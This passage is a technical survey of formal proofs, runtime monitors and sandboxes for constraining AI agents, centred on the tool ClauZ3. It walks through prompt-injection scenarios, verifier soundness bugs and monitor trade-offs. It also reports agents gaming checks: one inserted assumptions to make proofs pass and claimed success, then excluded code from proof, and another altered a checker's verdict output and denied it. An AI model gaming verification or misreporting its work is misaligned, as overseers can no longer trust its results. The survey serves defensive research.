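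ClauZ3's users have an easier task than the participants in either study. The prover has already established that the guarantee is true, so the user only has to judge whether it is strict enough, and `emails.only(["bob@example.com"])` is much shorter than most of the statements in the experiments. Kaufman and colleagues tested a similar judgment by asking participants how fully each postcondition described its function. The ratings rose with the number of bugs the postcondition could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18. Participants could tell strong statements from weak ones only slightly better than chance, which is not much to rely on if the user is the last safeguard.

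A short name can also hide a definition the user would not expect. "Only Bob" is true of a program that emails nobody, and the folder check in `only_write_under` can accept a path that leads out of the folder. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns of the same risk in temporal logic, a language for specifying behaviour over time. If users misunderstand a property, the tool checks it anyway, and nothing protects them from getting something they didn't want.

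### Translating a guarantee back into English

Translating the formal statement into English and comparing it with the original request may help the person who approves it. Claimcheck, an open tool that fernanda announced in *New open tool*, does this for lemmas, which are statements proved about a program. A language model first translates the lemma without seeing the request. The next step compares the translation with the request and flags any disagreement.

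Hiding the user's request from the translating model matters because the request could influence how the model describes the lemma. Suppose the user asked to spend at most $500 and the agent proved `max_spend(1000000)`. A model that had seen the request might write "spending stays within the user's limit". If the request is hidden, the model must use the number in the guarantee, and comparing its translation with the request can reveal that the proved limit is above $500.

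Socket, a site that displays the contents of software packages, has the instructions for reporting claimcheck's results. A claim is either confirmed or disputed, unless the tool can't find the lemma. For disputed claims, the tool also names the type of weakness. Applied to ClauZ3's guarantees, the four types might look like this:

| Type of weakness | Request | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | write only in the build folder | `only_write_under("")` |
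| Weakened postcondition | spend at most $500 | `max_spend(1000000)` |
| Narrowed scope | spend at most $500 across all accounts | a $500 cap on "card" alone |
| Wrong property | email only Bob | `max_spend(500)` |

The comparison relies on a language model, so it can miss a weak guarantee or wrongly flag a good one. These errors don't affect the proof, but the user may trust a wrong "confirmed". In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, explanations written by a model did not improve accuracy overall. Participants made worse judgements with poor explanations than with good ones, and were more confident with poor explanations than with none.

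ClauZ3 could translate guarantees into English without a model, because its vocabulary is small. Whoever writes the trusted layer could write one English sentence for each predicate, and the screen could fill in the addresses or amounts. This would fit the design note's requirement that the summary come from proof data. Plain English alone may not be enough, because Siu and colleagues found no significant benefit from it. Comparing the guarantee with the request on the user's behalf would save them more work, but that still takes a person or a model, because the request is in ordinary language.

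### The closest test of such a screen

No published study appears to test whether people decide well when shown proved guarantees on a screen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares prompts for each action with automatic handling and with standing rules that users write themselves, but its participants see descriptions of actions rather than proved guarantees.

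The closest experiment is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request doesn't reveal the problem.

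The approver's screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a one-sentence description of its consequence, with links to the evidence. The evidence comes from a trusted record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. The monitor behind the screen treats missing evidence as unknown, not as safe, as in ClauZ3's design.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on six safe and six unsafe requests:

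| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| adds the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| adds the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| presents the same facts as a linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the same information around its consequence is less certain. With that change, unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, and only 20 people used each screen.

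The third screen added both the user's restriction and the log, so the experiment cannot show how much the restriction contributed. The restriction would still be easy to add to ClauZ3's screen, where "spend no more than $500" could appear directly above `max_spend(1000000)`. Even with the best of the four screens, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

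## What does a valid proof leave unprotected?

A user can want exactly "emails only Bob", approve a program with a valid proof of it, and still find that Ann received an email. The prover reasons about a model of the program, and its result holds for the real run only under five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The trusted functions do what their descriptions say | `send_email` also sends a copy to an archive address |
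| The prover is sound | Z3 returns "unsat" for a formula that has a solution |
| The prover's model of Python matches the interpreter | Python takes a branch that the prover considered impossible |
| Every side effect goes through the trusted layer | the program reaches a mail server by another route |
| Nothing the proof relies on has changed since | a colleague edits `send_email` after the user approves |

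### The assumptions in ClauZ3

The prover skips the bodies of trusted functions, so it can't detect the archive copy. Deal's run-time checks also miss it, because no condition on `send_email` covers copies. According to ClauZ3's FAQ, the project moves trust from the agent to a small audited layer rather than eliminating it. The audit must also cover the contract vocabulary, because ClauZ3 builds guarantees by running the bodies of predicates such as `only` as ordinary Python. The project's language page lists this as a known trust boundary.

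A valid proof can miss a side effect where the prover's model differs from real Python, though some differences are harmless. ClauZ3's treatment of `and`, for example, can make it reject a good program but doesn't hide a side effect. A more serious difference is that, according to ClauZ3's June language page, the prover replaces whatever a trusted function returns with a dummy value that counts as true. If the real function returns false, a program that branches on the result can take a branch the proof did not account for. Newer versions appear to handle some return values properly, since the card-bill example depends on one. The prover also treats imports as having no effect, although Python runs a module's code when a program first imports it. A conformance test suite could find such differences by running many small programs through both the prover and Python, but the project did not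 have one in June.

The proof neither models nor restricts anything outside the trusted layer. ClauZ3 also does not isolate a program from the rest of the machine, as a full sandbox would. Its design note on approval describes the current protection as a conservative blocklist of obvious imports and risky built-in functions. A blocklist works only if its author thought of every way to bypass the trusted layer. Under the allowlist planned to replace the blocklist, the prover would reject any program that imports an unlisted module, directly or through another module, and `clauz3 run` would also block such imports during execution. Neither measure helps if the harness gives the agent another way to run code.

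Receipts could provide a second check in case the prover makes a mistake. The trusted functions do not check them yet, but under the planned design each function would verify that the receipt is still valid, belongs to this program, and permits this call with these arguments. If the prover wrongly accepted a program that emails Ann, `send_email` would reject the call because the receipt permits emails only to Bob. A spending cap would be harder to enforce this way because the functions would have to keep a running total.

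A change in the card balance after approval does not affect the proof, because the proof covers every balance. The proof is at risk only from changes to what the prover treated as known, such as the code of a trusted function or the initial state of the door locks. The program's hash in the approval request would not reveal such a change, because editing the trusted layer does not alter the hash.

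### Proved code that was still wrong

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software written by AI agents in which several faults remained despite valid proofs. The agents used SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to formal analysis. The verifier GNATprove turned the code into proof obligations and passed them to solvers such as Z3. The agents wrote the specifications, code and tests, ran the checks, and repaired whatever failed. Philipp started with GPT-5.5 and later switched to Claude Opus 4.8, with no observable change in quality. The human supervisor gave high-level direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, specifications or proof steps.

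GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, for 77,700 lines of code:

| Software | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | correct results for hashing, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange; no run-time errors in the rest |
| TLS 1.3 (secure web connections) and a chat client | 3,496 | no run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 2,696 | correct parsing; no run-time errors in the rest |
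| IKEv2 (private networks) | 2,039 | no run-time errors |
| SSH (secure remote login) | 1,190 | no run-time errors |
| Hash map, a data structure | 5,039 | correct results |

Excluding the hash map, which a human wrote, there are 44,241 proof obligations for the agents' code. For most of the collection, the proofs rule out run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and so exclude crashes and memory faults, but they don't rule out wrong results.

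The SSH software contained a wrong result of this kind. The two sides of an SSH connection compute each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
standard:         hash(K, H, X, session_id)
agent's version:  hash(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the two sides' opening exchange, and X is a letter that identifies the key. GNATprove proved every obligation because none of them specified the order of K, H and X. The opening handshake also succeeded, since it depends only on H. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server with the same mistake, both would have computed the same wrong key and the test would have passed.

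Another fault was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method designed to withstand quantum computers. The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but not for the larger ones. It passed every proof, and it passed the official test cases for the smallest version. Only the test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

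These proofs did not cover timing. An encryption routine can return correct results but take slightly longer for some keys than for others, which lets an attacker who measures the time learn something about the key. Philipp required the agent's code to pass two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect. The test results cover only the behaviour that the tools exercised.

The agent also tried to get around the prover. When its first version of ML-KEM, another key-exchange method, failed some proofs, the agent added statements that make GNATprove assume the missing facts, then reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp forbade such statements in the agent's instructions, but the agent then began to exclude parts of the code from proof. A complete ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the handling of network connections, has to stay outside the proof. Marking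 a function as trusted in ClauZ3 also excludes its body from proof, so an agent that writes programs must not be able to add trusted functions without review.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying comparable code by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, in which six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's time. Philipp's main lesson is that developers can rely on an agent only for properties on which it gets strong feedback. ClauZ3 gives an agent strong feedback about who receives an email, but none about whether the email is accurate.

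### Why a proof does not stop prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. The attack succeeds before the prover has anything to check, because the manipulated agent writes both the program and the guarantee that the prover compares it with.

In the earlier example with Eve, the user could still notice the attacker's address in the guarantee, because the agent had added it there too, but other attacks leave no sign in the guarantee.

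Suppose a user asks an agent to email Bob about an unpaid invoice. Hidden text in the invoice could make the agent email only Bob but tell him that the supplier's bank account has changed and give him the attacker's account number. The guarantee `emails.only(["bob@example.com"])` would still be true and as strict as the user wanted, even if the user had written it in advance. The attack works through the content of the message, which this guarantee does not restrict.

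The proof still limits what the attacker can do. Under the guarantee "emails only Bob", an agent manipulated by hidden text cannot secretly email a stranger, however persuasive that text is, because the prover doesn't follow instructions in the text it analyses.

The proof also helps against hidden text that the program reads after approval. The program is fixed by then, so an email it processes is only data and cannot add a recipient. If a trusted function passes that email to a language model, the hidden text may influence the model's answer, but that answer cannot make the program break the guarantee.

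### Who checks the prover?

One way to make a prover trustworthy is to keep the part that must be correct as small as possible. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built the smallest useful checker they could for proof-carrying code. It receives machine code for the Sparc processor, along with a proof that this code never executes an illegal instruction or accesses memory outside a given range. They compared its trusted computing base with those of systems that run Java programs:

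| System | Lines of trusted code |
|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues' checker | 2,668 |
| SpecialJ, a Java system that uses proof-carrying code | 36,000 |
| Other Java virtual machines | 50,000 to 200,000 |

Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, their checker would contain about one such bug and the largest virtual machine about 67. The rate may not apply to code that experts deliberately kept simple, but the comparison shows why the amount of code matters.

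The checking program makes up only 803 of the 2,668 lines. It is written in C, uses no library functions and compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a patient person to read instead of trusting the compiler. The other 1,865 lines contain the rules of logic, a description of the processor and the definition of safety. Appel and colleagues stress that an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem.

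They also considered having a computer prove that their checker is sound. But another program would have to check that proof, and they expected that program's trusted base to be larger than the one it was meant to verify. They concluded that such a proof could still give people more reason to trust the checker but not remove the need for trust.

ClauZ3 has no small checker of this kind, so the user has to trust all of Z3 as well as the code that translates Python into formulas.

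### Soundness bugs in deployed verifiers

Soundness bugs are hard to find by testing because a wrong "accepted" looks the same as a right one, whereas a crash is obvious. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in three SMT solvers, including 35 crashes and 4 soundness bugs. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. According to *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026), 22 of 301 bugs that an earlier study collected from the Rust compiler were soundness bugs. Existing testing tools had found crashes in the compiler but no soundness bugs.

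*A Formal Semantics for Java Symbolic Evaluation using Large-Block Encoding* (2026) notes that confidence in symbolic execution tools comes mainly from running them on many programs, which gives no formal assurance that the tools are correct.

Linux's widely deployed eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) verifier checks users' untrusted programs before the kernel runs them. OSV's *CVE-2026-31525* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes how the kernel's interpreter got wrong a division that the verifier had calculated correctly. The interpreter tried to make the smallest signed 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, positive before dividing it, but 2,147,483,648 is one too large for a signed 32-bit number. The value stayed negative, and the division gave a wrong result. Because the verifier had approved the program based on the right result, an attacker could use the difference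 to reach forbidden memory. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10.

In another case, with a severity of 8.8, the verifier was wrong. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), it failed to discard its old information about a register, a small storage slot in the processor, when the register received a new value. Suppose the register held 0 and then received a value between −100 and 0. The verifier kept only the overlap of the old and new ranges, so it treated the register as still holding exactly 0, even though it might hold −5 in a real run.

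Other protections can limit the damage from such bugs. Red Hat, which publishes a version of Linux, rated another verifier flaw, *CVE-2026-53081*, as moderate because its systems allow only the administrator to use eBPF.

### A proof checker with 13 bugs

A small proof checker can also be unsound. The eBPF verifier rejects many safe programs because it tracks the range of each value separately. Suppose a program writes u bytes into an 800-byte buffer, then fills the remaining 800 − u bytes. The verifier records only that both numbers are between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second write could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A system called BCF handles such cases with proof-carrying code. A solver outside the kernel produces a proof that the write is safe, and a program of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks the proof.

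*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) found 13 bugs in this checker. In one type of proof step, the checker accepted any equation without checking it. Another rule ignored that products can wrap around. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 is −128, but the rule treated the product as positive, so it could produce a false equation, from which any conclusion follows. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every formula, including formulas that describe unsafe programs.

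Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts only valid proofs. It rejects the forged ones, made the same decisions as the old checker on 1,588 real program files, and checks proofs 1.3 times faster in total. But the two proofs that connect its C code to the specification run to about 65,000 lines. Cai and colleagues wrote them with Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and rely on Lean, not on the AI tools, to check them.

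Keel still depends on the C compiler, on a description of the kernel functions it calls, and on the eBPF verifier, which determines what needs to be proved. A verifier bug like the one with the old register value could therefore let an unsafe program through.

### Agents that build checkers for solvers

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, applies the same idea to general-purpose solvers, including Z3. When a solver returns "sat", anyone can insert its values into the formula and check them. "Unsat" comes with no such values. In Philipp's system, it counts only if the solver also supplies a certificate that a verified checker accepts. A short certificate looks like this:

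```
given:  1. x or y
        2. x or not y
        3. not x or y
        4. not x or not y

steps:  5. x              from 1 and 2
        6. contradiction  from 5, 3 and 4
```

To check line 5, the checker assumes x is false. Line 1 then requires y to be true and line 2 requires y to be false, so x must be true. With x true, lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. The certificate lists which lines to use, so the checker never has to search and can be simple enough to verify.

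AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. For most types of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They generated one from a theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They wrote the other in Rust and verified it with a tool called Verus. Verus relies on Z3, so Philipp also had the checkers certify the Z3 answers used in their own verification.

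The checkers certified all 3,726 Z3 answers from 20 Rust packages, in about the same time Verus had taken to verify the packages. Three of the packages were the checkers' own code, and the other 17 were Philipp's own examples or small programs an agent had written to explore Verus. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't predict how the system would do on other people's code.

The work also uncovered soundness bugs in widely used tools. Z3 returned "unsat" on a query for a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members, although the full set is a solution. Sundance, another solver, produced a valid proof of a problem other than the one in its input. One proof checker accepted a final step that did not follow from anything.

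ClauZ3 could not use these checkers as they are. They do not certify queries about text, and checking "emails only Bob" requires comparing text. A spending cap needs only arithmetic, which the certificates cover, but the checkers currently accept only the kind of query that Verus produces. Certificates also do not show that the query sent to Z3 matches the claim being proved. Philipp knows of three bugs in Verus that let a false claim pass even though Z3's answer is correct. If ClauZ3 translated a shared list wrongly, a certificate for Z3's answer would not reveal the error.

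Philipp then tested the system's defences with planted defects. None of the 44 attacks on the checkers or on the translation into solver queries succeeded, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the surrounding rules did. For example, one rule blocked changes to the specifications made with editing tools, but not changes made in other ways. After repairs, the system stopped all the attacks, though Philipp notes that the repairs targeted these attacks and may not stop new variants. In an earlier trial, an agent told to attack the system altered the function that prints the checker's verdict, then reported that it had created nothing.

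ClauZ3's documented gaps are also mostly in the parts around the prover, such as the import blocklist and the unchecked receipts. Philipp's results suggest that an attacker would try those before looking for a bug in Z3.

### Mistakes and attackers

Pollack argued in 1996 that a bug in a compiler or computer was unlikely to make a proof checker accept a false proof. Appel and colleagues reply that security is different, because an attacker can study the checker, find a bug, and design a proof that exploits it. An honest mistake would have to trigger the same bug by accident.

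A proof is therefore most useful against mistakes, such as a wrong address or a rare branch that spends too much. It also stops an agent from overreaching, for example by copying in a colleague nobody mentioned, as long as the prover tracks that side effect and the guarantee limits it. If an agent has been manipulated, the proof limits it to harm that the guarantee permits, and a careful user who reads the guarantee may notice that it is too broad.

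The proof does not protect against harmful content in a permitted email, leaks through timing, or trusted functions that do more than described. It also fails against an attacker who can bypass the trusted layer, exploit a bug in the prover, or change something the proof relied on after the user approves the program.

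## Who should set the guarantee, and when is a runtime check better?

In ClauZ3, the agent that writes a program also proposes its guarantee, and the prover checks that guarantee before the program runs. In other systems, the guarantee can come from the user or the operator (the organisation that deploys the agent), and the check can happen while the agent is acting. Some systems verify the software through which the agent acts instead of the agent's program.

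### Choosing from a list

Kamran and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on the file-name task, designed their system for users who can't write formal specifications. The user picks a safety property from a predefined list, such as that no file path contains `..`, or that the program writes only to files ending in .txt or .md. The choice applies to every later request, and a team can also make it once for a whole project.

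All side effects have to go through an "effectful interface", a short list of functions such as `Open`, `Join`, `Read` and `Write`. It plays the same role as ClauZ3's trusted layer, but here the user's rule becomes part of the interface. For the property about `..`, the function that joins a folder and a file name gets an extra precondition, which in simplified form is:

```
Join(folder, name)  requires:  name does not contain ".."
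```

The model then has to write Dafny code that meets the preconditions at every call. If verification fails, it receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times. Each call has its own proof obligation, so Dafny can check the calls in a half-written function, which is useful for code completion.

For the file-name task, Kamran and colleagues selected three properties: no path that leads out of the folder, no empty strings, and no invalid characters. They wrote the preconditions for `Join` by hand. GPT-4 satisfied these by adding preconditions to its own function, so whoever calls that function must supply a safe file name. In this single feasibility test, GPT-4's verified code took about 3,350 tokens and cost 11 cents.

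The model can't weaken a property the user picked from a list. But a list written in advance can't contain every guarantee a user might need, such as that today's email goes to the right recipients. A precondition also applies to one call at a time, so it can't limit the total of several payments unless the interface keeps a running total.

### A plan fixed before the data arrives

In Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents*, the operator writes the rules and the agent writes a complete plan. According to ClauZ3's *Background And Related Work*, the agent plans from the user's goal and the descriptions of its tools alone, before it has read any outside data. A plan to summarise an inbox uses names for values that don't exist yet:

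```
emails  = fetch_email()
summary = summarize(emails)
send_email(to = "user@example.com", body = summary)
```

The verifier checks the plan against the operator's policy, and the system runs the plan only if it passes. Meijer compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form meant for data and the database executes them. In both cases, the system fails to separate instructions from data. Here, the plan is complete before the system opens the first email, so an email can't add a step.

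ClauZ3 also fixes the program before the program reads any data, but the agent may have read a malicious email before writing it. Meijer's design prevents this but excludes tasks such as "Read my emails and do what they ask," because the agent can't know the steps until it has read the emails.

In his 2026 talk, Meijer defends refusing every plan that the verifier can't prove safe. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Meijer argues that agents' plans are different because approving an unsafe plan is worse than rejecting a safe one, which the agent can easily replace. This argument is strongest when a provable plan exists. If the task needs something the verifier can't analyse, writing more plans won't help.

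Meijer also rejects Python altogether, because importing a module can run code that changes what addition does. His alternative, Universalis, is a language of simple logical rules that reads like English. ClauZ3 keeps Python's syntax but disallows the troublesome features, so agents can write in a language they know well. In his talk, Meijer argues from worked examples and gives no measurements of either approach.

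### A decision at every action

A runtime monitor doesn't need a complete plan. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FORGE. The operator writes the policy in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. FORGE records the agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Before each action with side effects, it evaluates the policy and allows or blocks the action.

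In their main example, an agent summarises a document from an outside vendor. Hidden text in the document causes it to read an internal file and try to email the contents to an attacker. This rule blocks the email:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

It means that FORGE denies action a if a sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the labels `Tainted` and `HasSecret` from each event to the events that depend on it. FORGE would allow an email that depended only on the vendor's document.

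FORGE assumes that whatever the model writes depends on everything in the history it was given, so it doesn't miss any influence, but it can block harmless actions. Under the rule above, an agent that still has both the vendor's document and the internal file in its history couldn't send even a birthday greeting to an outsider.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the cost of such caution on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, and in all four of these set-ups the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

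| Added protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| a model preselects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with a policy on each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The strict policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has seen untrusted content. The more precise policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target, such as an email address, came from. It allowed almost twice as many tasks to succeed, with the same monitor and nearly the same security. Even so, when nobody was attacking the agent, it completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks than without FORGE.

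Blocking an action can also help an agent finish its task, because FORGE returns the reason for the refusal, which the agent can use to correct its mistake. In simulated airline customer service, where the rules fill hundreds of lines, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. In retail it rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The median delay per decision was under a millisecond.

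FORGE can also enforce an order of events, which ClauZ3 can't express. In one case study, it stops a coding agent from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. A program can bypass the policy by opening a network connection without using the libraries that FORGE monitors.

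### A rule written from the user's request

FORGE's policy stays the same from task to task unless somebody changes it. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy from a request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". The model produces a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with its preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the function and uses the Python verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets its conditions. The function checks each action while the agent works.

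The proof therefore covers the function that makes the decisions but not the agent's program. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user must still check whether the model's conditions express what the user meant.

A second weakness is that a language model also supplies the function's inputs, by reading the agent's text. In an example from the system's instructions, the text mentions "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the expected list of recipients includes dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. Even a proved function could approve this guess while the email goes to a different address.

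On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in ten scenarios, VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to 0%. A model that judged each action against the rules also reduced the rate to 0%, but the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks with that check, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard.

These results don't show how much the formal proof contributed. Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, and the attack success rate had already fallen to 0% before they added formal verification.

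They also compared what the monitor should do when it finds a violation:

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| end the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| tell the agent and let it plan again, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| tell the agent and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation helps the agent to recover, as it did with FORGE, but it has to come with a block.

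### Proving the framework instead of the program

A monitor is itself a program, so one can prove that it never lets a forbidden action through. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for an agent framework, the software that receives a model's chosen actions and carries them out. In the proof, the model is a function that may return any action, and the verifier has to show that the framework still performs only what the policy permits. The proof makes no assumption about the model's training or intentions, so it stays valid if somebody replaces the model with a more capable one.

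Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework. Their policy lets it read files only inside a workspace folder, call only allowlisted tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny verified the design and then compiled it to Python.

The strength of such a guarantee depends on which actions the framework offers. If one of them is "run any shell command", the proof rules out very little. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach the outside world only through the framework, so Moon and Varshney recommend running a sandbox underneath.

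Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs in four runs on two small agents, and Dafny accepted all of them. But one way of generating the specifications produced a vacuous property. The model, which had access to the agent's code, left a field in the specification template empty because it didn't match anything the agent did. This made a safety property about the field's contents automatically true. The specification still passed all three quality checks, including one designed to detect vacuity. A guarantee can therefore be empty even when the agent doesn't set it.

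Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes checks for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each skill declares its capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and has to pass three checks:

- An analysis of the scripts looks for effects outside the declared capabilities.
- The software that handles the agent's tool calls refuses any call that needs an undeclared capability.
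- A search through short sequences of calls looks for a change in the world that the audit log doesn't record as approved.

The skill's producer supplies the results as a bundle of evidence. The user's software repeats the checks when it loads the skill, so the user doesn't have to trust the producer.

Metere's theorem assumes an analysis that never misses an effect, but the released tool scans scripts for known patterns and can miss code its author didn't anticipate. The evidence that the tool works is 53 unit tests and a demonstration skill. Capabilities are also much coarser than ClauZ3's guarantees, so a skill allowed to use the network to email Bob is also allowed to email Ann.

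### Analysing the tools

ClauZ3, FORGE and PocketFlow all rely on tools behaving as described. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `write_file` tool that writes a file, as described, but also sends the file's length to an outside statistics service.

Their system analyses a tool's code in advance and lists its possible effects, which exposes the hidden report. The analysis can't determine where `write_file` will write, because the path arrives only when the agent calls the tool. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or network address during the call. The user's software sends the limits with each call, for example "write only in the workspace". A further analysis checks that every effect is inside a sandbox and that the tool can't alter the limits.

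Adam and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| one sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one scenario, an agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. This is harmless unless the file contains a secret key. The single sandbox allowed it with or without a key because its fixed rules ignored the file's contents. The combined system could hide the file or cut off the network for that one call.

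Six cases are enough to illustrate the idea but not to estimate how often it works. Adam and colleagues also assumed that a correct policy was available for each request. They tested tools written in Rust and expect more needless rejections when analysing Python.

### Who can weaken the rule, and who knows the task

| System | Who writes the rule | What the system checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
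| ClauZ3 | the agent | the program, before it runs |
| Kamran and colleagues | the user, from a list | the program, before it runs |
| Guardians | the operator | the plan, before it runs |
| FORGE | the operator | each action, during the run |
| VeriGuard | a model, from the user's request | the policy function in advance, then each action |
| Moon and Varshney | a model, from a trusted template | the framework, in advance |
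| Metere | the skill's author | the scripts before loading, then each tool call |
| Adam and colleagues | left open | the tool's code in advance, then each effect |

An agent writes its guarantee after receiving the task, so the guarantee can name the one person who should receive today's email. But the agent can also name a thousand people, either because that makes the proof easier or because an attacker has manipulated the agent. The agent can't loosen an operator's rule in this way, but the operator has to write the rule before knowing the task. "Email only customers" is a sensible rule for a sales department, but it still allows an agent to send one customer's invoice to all the others. If the operator makes the rule stricter, the agent may be unable to do its job, as with FORGE's strict policy.

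The two kinds of rule work well together. The operator can set an outer limit for every program, and the agent can promise something narrower for each one. ClauZ3's approval rules can already serve as the outer limit. The user then has to judge only what the narrower promise adds, such as whether this customer should get this invoice.

### One report, forty customers

The choice between a proof, a monitor and a sandbox is easiest to see on a single task. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the September report to the company's 40 customers, and the agent writes a program with one email too many:

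```python
@clauz3.guarantee(contracts.addresses_from(UserRow, "email"))
@clauz3.guarantee(contracts.only_where({"customer": True}))
def main() -> None:
    report = read_file("/repo/reports/september.txt")
    for user in db_query("users", where={"customer": True}):
        send_email(user.email, report)
    send_email("eve@example.net", report)
```

ClauZ3's prover would reject this program because Eve's address doesn't come from a database row, and nobody would receive an email. A monitor with the rule "email only customers" would let the 40 emails to customers go out and then block the one to Eve. A sandbox that allows connections only to the database and the mail server would let all 41 emails through, because they all go to the same mail server. The prototype built by Adam and colleagues has a similar limit. It filters web traffic by domain, so it treats reading a post on a site the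 same as publishing one.

For this mistake, the monitor produces the best result, since every customer has the report and Eve doesn't. The monitor does worse if it blocks the program partway through the list. If the operator allows at most 30 emails per run, the monitor would stop the program after 30 customers, and those 30 might get a second copy if the agent started it again. The prover would reject the program before it sent any emails, even in a month with only 25 customers, because the query can return up to 100 rows.

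Other faults give different results. In this comparison, the monitor also blocks emails that depend on files labelled as sensitive, and the sandbox allows the program to read only the reports folder:

| What the program does | Proof | Monitor | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| emails Eve after the customers | rejects the program | blocks only Eve's email | allows it |
| leaves out the customer filter | rejects the program | blocks emails to non-customers | allows it |
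| adds private notes from another folder | accepts it, unless a guarantee limits file reads | blocks the emails if the notes have the label | blocks the read |
| sends the report to another server directly | rejects the unsupported library call | misses it if it doesn't watch that route | blocks the connection |
| uses a harmless `while` loop | refuses to run it | allows it | allows it |
| emails Eve because someone added her to the customer table | accepts it | allows it | allows it |

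All three rely on the customer table being correct, so none of them catches the last fault, and somebody has to protect the table itself.

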